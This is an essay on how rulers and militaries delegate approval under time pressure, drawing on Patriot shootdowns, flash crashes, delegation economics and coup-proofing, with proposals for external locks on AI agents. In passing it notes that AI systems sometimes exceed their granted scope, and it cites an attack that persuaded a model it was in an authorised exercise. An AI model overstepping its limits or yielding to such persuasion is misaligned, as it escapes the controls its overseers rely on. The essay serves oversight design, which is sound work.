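That December, in an interview published by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy said he probably would not have chosen "as prudently" if he had needed to act in the first 24 hours. He was defending his own decision, but he had some evidence. Several members of Congress had suggested a different course when he told them about the missiles, and he thought five days with the alternatives would have changed their minds too.

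Kennedy was also determined to give Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to think before the US sank a Soviet ship. The Saturday Evening Post (1962) reported that about two dozen Soviet ships were heading for the blockade and that Kennedy's advisers were nearly certain they would have to sink one within hours.

The break-even test must account here for the chance of catching a mistake growing with time. Waiting another day is worthwhile if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by its harm and by the added chance of catching it, exceeds the harm done by the delay. Suppose the first plan has a 30% chance of starting a war, which would do 1,000 units of harm, and another day's discussion raises the chance that someone will see the danger by five percentage points. That day prevents an expected 0.3 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 15 units of harm.

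Waiting also did fairly little harm, partly by luck. George notes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that the United States found the missiles before they were operational, which let Kennedy deliberate at length. Each day brought them closer to readiness, and if the flight that found them had come some weeks later, the same discussion would have been far more dangerous. In Normandy, the harm from waiting grew by the hour, and nobody used the time to improve the plan.

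### When both sides' machines are fast

If both sides in a conflict remove the human approver, neither has time to reconsider. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, calls this danger a "flash war" in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He compares it to flash crashes in financial markets, where trading programs react to one another in milliseconds and prices collapse before anyone can intervene.

In a military version, one side's defensive software might mistake a routine network scan for an attack and jam the other side's radar. That side's software might then treat the jamming as preparation for a strike and fire first. Each system would have followed its instructions, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

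After the crash of 2010, US stock markets adopted circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests similar safeguards for military AI that would temporarily restrict automated operations at signs of dangerous escalation. But unlike an exchange, which can stop every trader at once, a country can stop only its own forces. Pausing alone gives up the same advantage as Viteznik's five seconds, so an effective circuit breaker would probably need an agreement between rivals.

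Nobody has observed a flash war, and some analysts are less worried. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks will make leaders more careful about where they use algorithms, and calls the evidence on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems "nascent". CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the balance of AI capabilities between states is unlikely to affect how much risk of escalation they perceive. This is somewhat reassuring about leaders' deliberate decisions, but less so about an exchange that ends before they hear of it.

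Escalation within minutes also needs weapons that act within minutes. Armoured divisions are too slow, but cyber weapons, jammers and short-range missiles could be fast enough. The case for removing the human approver is strongest for these weapons because they act so quickly, but their speed also makes removing the approver dangerous. A partial answer is to treat defence and retaliation differently. Software that disconnects its own side's computers or shoots down a missile already in flight gives the opponent's systems little new to react to. A strike on the opponent's territory gives them much more to react to, and it can usually wait for a person's approval.

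## Can rules set in advance replace approval in real time?

A ruler who has no time to approve an interception can decide beforehand which kinds of object her forces should shoot at, though she gives up her say over individual missiles. Deciding may take her as long as before, but she does it once, and machines can then apply the decision thousands of times without further approval. This works only if she can describe the cases well enough before they happen.

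### The parts of a standing rule

Suppose a warship's captain wants the ship to defend itself when an attack comes too fast for the crew to respond. She has to decide at least five things in advance. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Question | The captain's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets the rule off? | An object approaching faster than 600 metres a second that sends no friendly signal |
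| Bounds | How far may the machine go? | Only within 20 km, two missiles per object, eight in all |
| Passing up | Which cases must a person decide? | Slower objects that come within 20 km and send no signal |
| Default | What if nobody answers in time? | Hold fire |
| Expiry | When does the permission end? | At dawn, or when the ship leaves the area |

The default for when the approver doesn't answer in time is easy to overlook, and it is also hard to choose. Airliners and many cruise missiles fly at about 250 metres a second, so either would cover 20 km in 80 seconds. If the officer on watch doesn't answer, holding fire would spare an airliner but could lose the ship to a missile. The captain has to choose which mistake she would rather risk before she knows what is coming.

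The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive, notes that the area limit was new that year. He also notes that training, doctrine and similar measures once had to "ensure" that weapons behave as intended, and now need only provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

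In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, gives two examples of how much the surroundings matter. One is CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy anchored in deep water from 1979. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo without human approval. The rule was crude but fairly safe, because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the mines lay.

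The other example is LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never put it into service because the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew with the area and length of the search. A radio link would have let the weapon refer uncertain targets to an operator, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit. So a rule that can't refer hard cases to a person needs a setting where such cases are rare.

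### How commanders turn intent into settings

For decades, armed forces have run weapons on rules set in advance. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists three US systems that can select and attack targets without a human under defined conditions. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at close range, Aegis manages a warship's air defence, and Patriot defends an area on land against aircraft and missiles.

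According to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the Aegis radar can track more than 100 targets at once. Spending 30 seconds on each of 100 targets would take an officer 50 minutes, so the crew adjusts the system's reactions in advance. These settings, which sailors call "doctrine", can determine which weapon responds and how many missiles it fires, depending on the rules of engagement and the ship's readiness. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires the manual to cover how to enter them by hand.

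Air defenders also use two-word orders to set a whole unit's rules for firing. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a direct order. *Machines Under Command*, an opinion piece in The American Mind, proposes using the same statuses for autonomous weapons, with "hold" in crowded cities so that a human authorises each attack.

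The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes setting rules in advance as delegating control to a machine while keeping command. This is a fair description if the commander understands the settings and can change them in time, but Patriot crews in Iraq had trouble with both.

### Only one action in ten thousand

Suppose a ruler's agents carry out a million actions a day under standing rules, and she can review 100. She can then review at most one action in 10,000. If the agents' work grows tenfold, that share has to fall to one in 100,000. As the work grows, she must therefore keep raising any threshold such as "ask before spending more than €10,000", and she will no longer decide some matters that she used to.

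Software can pick out a few decisions from a very large number. Anthropic's screening blocked about one agent decision in 47,000, which would be about 21 a day if agents made a million decisions daily. But it screened for dangerous actions, and "things the ruler would want to decide" is a much vaguer category.

A vague category is a problem because even a small error rate would send her far too many requests. Suppose 100 of the million actions deserve her attention, and a filter finds 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. She would get about 10,100 requests, and on average only one in about 100 would deserve her attention. For half of the requests to be worthwhile, a filter that still found 99 cases could wrongly flag only 99 of the other 999,900 actions, or about one in 10,000. A filter that strict would probably miss many more of the cases she cares about.

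She could tell the software to rank the cases and send her the 100 most serious. That keeps her workload constant, but the number of serious cases she doesn't decide then depends on how many arise that day. If an attack or a financial panic produces 1,000, she decides 100 and the default applies to the other 900, so the choice of default matters most on those days.

Checking a sample of the actions the rules allow would help her find faults in the rules, but only common ones. Suppose she spends 20 of her 100 daily reviews on actions picked at random. If 1% of all actions are faulty, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one within ten days. If one in 10,000 is faulty, which is still 100 faulty actions every day, she needs nearly a year to have a 50% chance of seeing one. These figures assume that she recognises every faulty action she reviews.

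### Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile units fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

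Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which is management by consent, and an automatic mode, which is management by exception. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where anything that looked like a warhead probably was one. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, warned against relying on the automatic mode, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode.

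Accounts of how long the operators had in 2003 vary. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, which dates the war to 2004, gives them about 15 seconds to veto the computer, and Viteznik gives the operator in the Tornado case less than ten. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. For the Tornado, the inquiry's figure deserves more weight because the investigators had the crew's witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Their summary also describes the crew launching the missile, which sounds closer to consent than to a missed veto.

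A minute wasn't enough for the battery's crew to catch the mistake because everything on the screen fit the rule. Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without its aircrew knowing, so it didn't answer the battery's signal. The battery was also missing one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators concluded that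 the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement and found no negligence.

The rule failed partly because enemy missiles were so rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of them, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights. The batteries engaged only nine real missiles, so those two aircraft made up 18% of their eleven targets. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

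After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, so the order had the effect of a command to shoot. With no real missile to hit, the interceptor struck the nearby F/A-18.

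Central Command, by contrast, found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, that they grew more confident because their reports agreed, and that the centre ordered the launch, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the improvised safeguard helped cause the second accident, because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in.

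The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Within weeks, the rules had gone from letting Patriot fire too easily to possibly stopping it from firing at all, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles.

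### Trading programs that followed their instructions

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced this "flash crash" largely to one standing rule. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, with no limit on price or time.

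Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size had taken the same firm more than five hours. The futures exchange disputed that this program caused the crash. Whether or not it did, a price limit would have stopped it from selling into a collapsing market.

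An automatic rule at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and trading then steadied. The regulators later wrote similar rules for individual shares. Under the system in force since 2013, a share can't trade outside a band around its recent average price, and if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The default here is to do nothing, which suits a stock market because most investors lose little by waiting five minutes.

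Even this careful rule worked badly on 24 August 2015, when the whole market fell sharply at the opening and the bands triggered nearly 1,300 halts in a day. Many of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it harder to value a fund when they couldn't trade it or some of the shares inside it.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. New orders set off a disused function on the eighth server. The function kept buying and selling because it could no longer register that an order was complete, and it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

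The SEC faulted Knight for having no overall limit that would automatically stop its orders once they put more capital at risk than the firm could afford to lose. At an average loss of roughly $10 million a minute, a $20 million limit would have stopped the program in about two minutes. Before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault, but they were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers.

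### How much freedom should a rule leave?

Knight shows the danger of a rule with no bounds, but bounds can also be too tight. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed where to set them in work from the late 1970s and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, someone with authority depends on an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't pay the agent to behave as she wishes, so she can only decide which choices to permit.

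Suppose a province needs between €0 and €100 million of flood relief, with every amount equally likely. The local official knows the right amount but always wants to spend €20 million more than the ruler would. The ruler's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large counts four times as much.

If he chooses freely, he always overspends by €20 million, and the loss is 400. If she fixes the sum at €50 million, she is often far off, and the average loss is 833. A cap of €80 million reduces the average loss to 293. When the province needs less than €60 million, he still overspends by €20 million. When it needs between €60 million and €100 million, he spends €80 million, which is right on average.

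In this example the best cap is 100 minus the official's bias, because the cap then equals the average need in the cases where it stops him. For a bias b of up to 50:

average loss with the best cap = b² − 4b³/300

| Extra amount the official wants (€ million) | Loss with free choice | Loss with a fixed €50 million | Best cap (€ million) | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 833 | 90 | 87 |
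| 20 | 400 | 833 | 80 | 293 |
| 30 | 900 | 833 | 70 | 540 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 833 | 50 | 833 |

The more the official's wishes differ from hers, the less freedom she should give him. At a bias of 50 he would always spend up to the cap, so the cap works as a fixed rule. A tight rule is also better when she can predict the need well. If the need only varies between €40 million and €60 million, fixed spending of €50 million gives a loss of 33, compared with 400 if the official is free to choose and overspends by €20 million. She benefits from giving him freedom when he knows a lot that she doesn't and mostly wants what she wants.

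Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), worked out when it is best to permit every choice within a single range. Sometimes it is better to forbid the choices in the middle. Suppose floods are either minor, needing €10 million, or disastrous, needing €90 million, and an approver lets an official spend only one of those two sums. After a minor flood the official would like to spend €30 million, but he spends €10 million because it is the closer of the two permitted sums. With only a cap of €90 million, he would have spent the €30 million.

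The theory supports letting machines choose freely within limits, but it assumes that whoever sets the limits knows the range of possible needs and the size of the machine's bias. It also assumes that the machine has correct information about its situation. But Patriot's software mistook an aircraft for a missile, and a cap on how far it could go would have reduced the damage without correcting the mistake. AI systems also sometimes exceed the scope people give them, so the limits may not hold.

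### What the ruler loses

When rules replace real-time approval, the most obvious loss is the approver's judgment in cases she did not foresee. She can tell a system to ask when it is unsure, but the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 met every criterion for engagement, so the system did not flag it as doubtful. Hawley reports that operational tests of later Patriot software still produced similar incidents, particularly when events did not go as planned.

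Opponents can also learn the rule. A supplier who finds out that invoices above €10,000 go to a person can send ten invoices for €9,900 each. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating futures prices with large orders he meant to cancel, which misled programs that traded on visible orders. US authorities said he had also done it on the day of the flash crash, though economists disagree about how much he contributed. Shanahan (2025) expects countermeasures to spread along with autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to account for deception from the start of design.

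Keeping the rule secret or varying the thresholds at random would make it harder to exploit, but would also cause problems for the ruler's own side. Friendly pilots need to know how to avoid being mistaken for a missile, and honest suppliers need to know when to expect a delay.

The remaining drawback is that rules set in advance shift influence to whoever writes them. The people who programmed Patriot's criteria, months or years earlier and without the Tornado in mind, did more to decide its fate than the Patriot crew did. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. Its cases include the Patriot shootings and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Other research attributes the Vincennes disaster to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it.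 Both explanations could be true, since software that presents information badly adds to a crew's load. But if the software's designers share responsibility, more automation would give people like them more influence.

A ruler could try to check the rules herself. If her state ran on 10,000 settings and she spent six minutes on each, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or 100 ten-hour days, and many would have changed before she finished. An official could protect a friend without disobeying her by writing a definition that leaves the friend out. She would notice only if she happened to read that line and understood what it did.

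### Deciding earlier, or blocking until someone decides

Several recent proposals try to put human intent into a system before anyone uses it. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, wants the Pentagon to reframe its debate about human involvement in lethal autonomous weapons, and works through missions such as protection and denying terrain to an enemy. These missions are promising because a defended perimeter, like CAPTOR's deep water, can limit what the weapon will encounter. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification before the government signs a contract, arguing that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Certification would subject the rule-writers' choices to outside review, but it would do less about cases that neither the writers nor the reviewers imagined.

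Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also shift human authority to the design stage as machines become more autonomous, but keep compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. This offers some protection against surprises, because an unforeseen chain of events may still cross a threshold set in advance. But somebody must be available to respond at each checkpoint, and a ruler with 100 reviews a day can cover very few of them.

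Another approach is to block an action until someone has authorised it. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, wants a mechanism outside the AI system to check the system's authority at the moment it acts. The system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived. Harmless and reversible actions could go ahead without a pause.

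Putting the check outside the AI helps against opponents who learn the rule. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers persuaded a model that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. A separate lock can't be persuaded in that way, but it can still receive false information, as Patriot did when the Tornado's equipment stayed silent. If a weapon aborts by default, the enemy can also stop it by jamming the commander's radio. After the Air Force's order in 2003, inaction was the dangerous default for Patriot. Oktenli's design suits strikes better than missile defence, because a missed strike usually does less harm than a wrong one.

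Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, apply a similar idea to software agents. Their "behavioral envelope" is a file that lists what each agent may do. Separate software then allows, blocks, edits or escalates each action the file covers. In their example, a team of agents may spend one dollar, run for three minutes and make 40 calls to a language model, and must ask a person before writing a note. Because the envelope covers the whole sequence of actions as well as individual steps, it would in principle catch the supplier's ten small invoices, provided someone had set a limit on the total.

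A prototype was tested on three example applications, with 50 runs each and faults deliberately introduced in half the runs. A script approved every request for human review, so the test showed that the software pauses for approval, but not how well people would judge the requests.

The most useful feature for a ruler is that the agents can't loosen their own limits. Any change needs separate authorisation, which she could reserve for herself. She can't approve a million actions a day, but she might manage five rule changes, with an hour for each. This would protect her against officials who quietly add exceptions, but not against flaws in the original rules. It would also attract people who want something from the state, since a rule change would be worth far more to them than a single approval. If fifty proposals arrived each day, she would again have to skim them, leave most of them waiting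 or let someone else decide.

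## Can human deputies carry the load?

Suppose the ruler's agents send 1,000 requests an hour. At six minutes each, those requests take 100 hours to review, so 100 approvers must be on duty at all times. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 100 posts require 420 people. Even a small state employs far more officials than that. But adding deputies doesn't help when a decision can't wait six minutes, as when a missile will land in ninety seconds.

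Exactly 100 approvers would have no spare time, and their backlog would keep growing. If 110 were on duty and shared a single queue, the average request would wait only about eight seconds before someone started to read it, because one of them would finish a review every three or four seconds and could take whatever came next. If each had a separate queue, the average wait would be an hour, although everyone would be just as busy. Operators do markedly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and keeping everyone at or below that level would take 143 people on duty and 600 employed.

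Those 600 people would decide 24,000 requests a day, and the ruler could check 100 of those decisions. Each deputy would decide about 280 requests a week, and she would check roughly one of them.

### Sharing work and passing up hard cases

Invoices suit this arrangement because nobody needs to compare one with another. Some decisions require comparison, such as which of many proposed projects to pay for. The economist Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many managers it needed and how long it took to act on new information.

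Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe the fastest hierarchy he found. With N items and P people, it takes:

time = N / P + log₂(P)

Suppose there are 1,024 proposals, and a person takes a minute to read one and compare it with the best so far. One person needs 17 hours. If 32 people share the work, each reads 32 proposals and picks the best, which takes 32 minutes. Then they pair up, and one of each pair compares the two favourites. Five rounds of this leave one proposal, so the whole job takes 37 minutes. With 512 people it takes 11 minutes, and adding more people barely helps because each round of comparison has to wait for the one before it.

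A ruler might prefer all her deputies to report to her directly, so that no powerful intermediary stands between them. She then has to compare all their favourites herself. The shortest possible time for this is 64 minutes, with 32 deputies. With 512 deputies it takes 514 minutes, because she has 512 favourites to read. To get below 64 minutes, she must let deputies reject proposals that she never sees.

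Schulte and Grüner also let managers make mistakes, and found that Radner's hierarchy still led to better choices than the two more regular designs they compared it with. But they assumed that all the managers want the same thing, which is optimistic for a ruler's officials.

Information also ages while it travels up the hierarchy. In Van Zandt's model in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002), the top office has the widest view but the oldest information, and lower offices know less but have learned it more recently. If information loses a tenth of its value every hour, a five-hour-old report is worth 59% of a new one. Van Zandt finds that when the surroundings change faster, the best organisations are smaller and leave more decisions to lower offices. When managers work faster, the best organisations are larger and leave fewer decisions to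 lower offices. So a ruler whose agents speed up events, while her officials read no faster, should delegate more.

She might still want the hardest cases for herself. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes an organisation in which ordinary workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. Suppose the first level of deputies settles 90% of the 1,000 requests an hour and sends the other 100 to a second level. The second level settles 90% of those and sends the remaining ten to the ruler, which is all she can handle in an hour. She then decides 1% of the cases, chosen for their difficulty.

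This is probably the best use of her time, but the hardest cases also take the longest, because three people review each one in turn. Deputies must also recognise which cases are hard. A deputy who doesn't understand a request may settle it as routine, and one who wants to hide something will do so deliberately.

### Why an overloaded superior signs anyway

Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* how a deputy can gain control of decisions that still formally belong to the ruler. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth, but each can put effort into finding out.

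The superior learns enough to judge with probability E, and then picks the project that is best for her and gains B. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who has learned enough with probability e. He proposes the project he likes best, which on average gives her only a fraction α of B. She approves it anyway, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and doing nothing gains nothing. If neither of them knows enough, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort:

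her average gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The subordinate has real authority when he knows enough and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If she gets busier, E falls, and e rises because he works harder when she is less likely to overrule him. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a fully satisfactory project is worth 100 to her.

| How far the deputy shares her aims | She knows enough in 50% of cases, he does in 40% | She knows enough in 10%, he does in 90% |
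|---|---|---|
| Mostly (α = 0.8) | 66 | 75 |
| Very little (α = 0.2) | 54 | 26 |

The deputy's choice prevails in 20% of cases when his boss has time and in 81% when she is overloaded. If he mostly wants what she wants, his extra effort more than makes up for her loss of control. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the head of a firm should always take on more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they will then believe she is too busy to interfere. If the deputy wants something else, the same overload halves her gain.

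She could also hand over the formal right to decide. She would lose something only when she and the deputy both know enough and disagree. In the overloaded case with the less loyal deputy, the right to overrule him is worth about 7 units out of 100. If she reads only one case in 240, like the ruler with 24,000 requests a day, it is worth about 0.3. The right is worth more if a deputy could do something catastrophic, such as attempt an invasion, because she would probably hear about it without reading the file. Aghion and Tirole accept that a superior may need to keep formal authority in such cases.

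Urgency has much the same effect as overload. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can investigate a proposal for as long as she likes, but the proposal loses its value after a fixed date. She checks less as the date approaches, and if she trusts the subordinate enough she approves at once. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a subordinate with a proposal she would dislike might deliberately submit it late. A ruler could treat last-minute requests with more suspicion, but in a real emergency all requests are last-minute.

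Deputies may also have reasons to withhold information from her. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ widely from hers does better by keeping what he knows to himself, because she would use it to overrule him. The deputies she most needs to check are therefore the least likely to tell her what they know.

### Stating the aim and leaving the means

Armed forces delegate through what they call mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army of the nineteenth century. A commander states what she wants to achieve and why, and her subordinates decide how.

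Suppose a general wants to stop enemy reserves from crossing a river, and she orders a battalion to hold the northern bridge. If the enemy builds another crossing two miles south, the battalion's commander can follow his orders and still let the reserves across, unless he asks for new ones in time. If she had ordered him to keep the reserves on the far bank until noon, he could have moved at once. The second order covers a case she didn't foresee, which a standing rule for a machine often fails to do. Giving orders of this kind, known as mission command, also leaves her with fewer requests to answer, so it eases both the capacity limit and the delay in reaching her.

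Delegation depends on competent subordinates who understand the commander's aim as she does and want to achieve it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means that both e, the probability that the subordinate learns what each option would yield, and α, the probability that the subordinate's preferred option is also the superior's, must be high. US Army doctrine lists competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and a willingness to accept risk among its principles. Building these takes years of training together, and a commander must accept decisions she wouldn't have made herself.

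The German army inherited this tradition, yet in June 1944 its reserve tanks in France waited ten hours for Hitler's consent to move against the Normandy landings. By then he no longer trusted his generals, and six weeks later a group of army officers tried to kill him with a bomb.

### Strikes outside the war zones

A US president has little reason to fear a coup, so American policy on drone and air strikes is a clearer test of what happens when leaders delegate approval. In May 2013, President Obama issued rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", notably in Yemen and Somalia. Officials in several departments reviewed each proposed target, and if they disagreed, the president decided. A target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and officers needed near certainty that no civilian would die.

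President Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from these rules in March 2017, after the head of US Africa Command, General Thomas Waldhauser, asked for more flexibility and quicker decisions. In October, Trump replaced the rules. Under the new ones, Washington approved a general plan for each country and commanders chose targets within it. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat. When President Biden's staff reviewed the plans in 2021, they found that some had kept the requirement of near certainty for women and children but relaxed it for adult men.

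The military counted about 15 strikes in Somalia in 2016, 35 in 2017 and 63 in 2019. In Yemen, strikes roughly tripled in 2017, to more than 120. No public record shows how many hours the change saved on a typical strike, so the only evidence on speed is these totals and the commanders' testimony.

The results are harder to judge, because nobody can say how strong al-Shabaab, the main target in Somalia, would have been without the additional strikes. The group still controlled much of the countryside when Trump left office, and in January 2020 it killed three Americans at an airfield in Kenya, but the strikes could still have weakened it. Africa Command insisted for years that its strikes had killed no civilians. In March 2019 Amnesty International published evidence that five strikes had killed 14, and weeks later the command admitted that a different strike had killed a woman and a child.

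Biden required White House approval for strikes again in January 2021, and strikes in Somalia stopped for six months. The next one, in July, went ahead without that approval under an exception for emergencies. The Pentagon said the commander already had authority to defend Somali partner forces under attack. In 2025 the second Trump administration restored commanders' wider powers, and strikes in Somalia soon passed the 2019 total.

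Strike numbers thus rose and fell as the level of approval changed under three administrations, which is fairly good evidence that the level matters. This does not show that delay alone had held the numbers down, because the president who delegated approval also wanted more strikes and accepted weaker conditions for them, giving commanders more freedom over whom to kill as well as quicker answers.

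### Why rulers who fear coups resist

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top whatever she tells her staff. This is plausible in a company, because courts will support the owner. An autocrat has no such court, so she can overturn a general's order only if his soldiers obey her instead of him.

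*The Dictator's Army* (Talmadge 2015) examines how armies handle promotion, training, command and the flow of information. Rulers who fear a coup tend to promote loyal officers over able ones. They limit large exercises because these bring armed units and their commanders together. They make officers ask permission before moving troops and discourage them from talking to one another. Each practice makes a conspiracy harder but also makes the army slower and clumsier in battle.

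Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that wealth, population and technology don't explain well why some armies are good and others bad, since some states have all three and still fail to build competent forces. Her book compares North with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. Iraq is especially useful because its army changed under the same ruler.

When Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, he had serious security problems at home and few abroad. An article in War on the Rocks uses Talmadge's framework to argue that he had built his army to prevent a coup, and that it proved unable to win the war. He also considered domestic opinion in how he fought. According to the Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War*, he drafted only about 30,000 men a year until 1985, from a yearly cohort of around 135,000.

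The war went badly for Iraq. Iran recaptured the city of Khorramshahr in 1982 and took the Faw peninsula, at the head of the Gulf, in 1986. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses captured records and newer histories of the war to argue that Saddam changed all four practices because he came to see the threats he faced differently. Commanders got more say over operations, and the Republican Guard, originally meant to protect the regime, became a large, well-trained force. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in less than two days. More victories followed, and the war ended in August.

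There are other explanations for the recovery. Iran was exhausted by 1988, and Iraq had far more tanks and used chemical weapons. But Iraq also had advantages in equipment earlier in the war and did not win. IDA, a US defence research institute, concludes that initiative and professionalism mattered more in that war than "mere muscle and technology", which supports Talmadge.

Saddam had moved authority to a small group of professionals, but little of it went further down, so this was not mission command. The analyst Kenneth Pollack argues that Iraq's staff officers planned the 1988 offensives in minute detail and had units rehearse until they could carry out the plans almost by rote. This allowed Iraq to win carefully prepared battles, but it would have helped less in a fight that did not go as planned.

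After the war, the threat from Iran shrank and Saddam tightened his control again. He soon removed Maher Abd al-Rashid, one of his most successful generals, from command. Talmadge links the Iraqi army's poor performance in later wars to this shift in threats and practices.

Saddam's fear had some basis. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, judged that headquarters officers could start a coup but not sustain one, and that only the Republican Guard units near Baghdad were strong enough to succeed. He also needed those units most against foreign enemies. He surrounded them with rival forces and several security services, and it worked. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) notes that many observers expected a military coup after his defeat in Kuwait in 1991, but few still did by the end of the decade. He stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him in 2003.

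### What it costs to keep deputies safe

A ruler can let 600 people approve invoices and building permits without much risk to herself, because none of them commands troops. The danger comes from deputies who control soldiers, police, communications or large sums of money. They are probably a small minority, but they include the people who have to decide fastest. An air defence commander who must telephone the palace before firing is no threat to the ruler, but may fire too late to stop an aircraft. The problem is most severe when a government authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

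She can reduce the danger by dividing authority so that no deputy has too much. The three common ways to do this all slow decisions.

Narrow mandates limit what a deputy may approve. A commander might have full authority to shoot down aircraft near the border but none to move a battalion towards the capital. Anything outside a mandate goes to the ruler. If there are 1,000 requests an hour and she can review only ten, the mandates would have to cover at least 99% of cases. If they covered 95%, she would receive 50 an hour. Narrow mandates work well for firing at aircraft, because the ruler can define the task and the deputy rarely needs to go beyond it, but they work badly for putting down a rebellion or fighting a fast-moving war.

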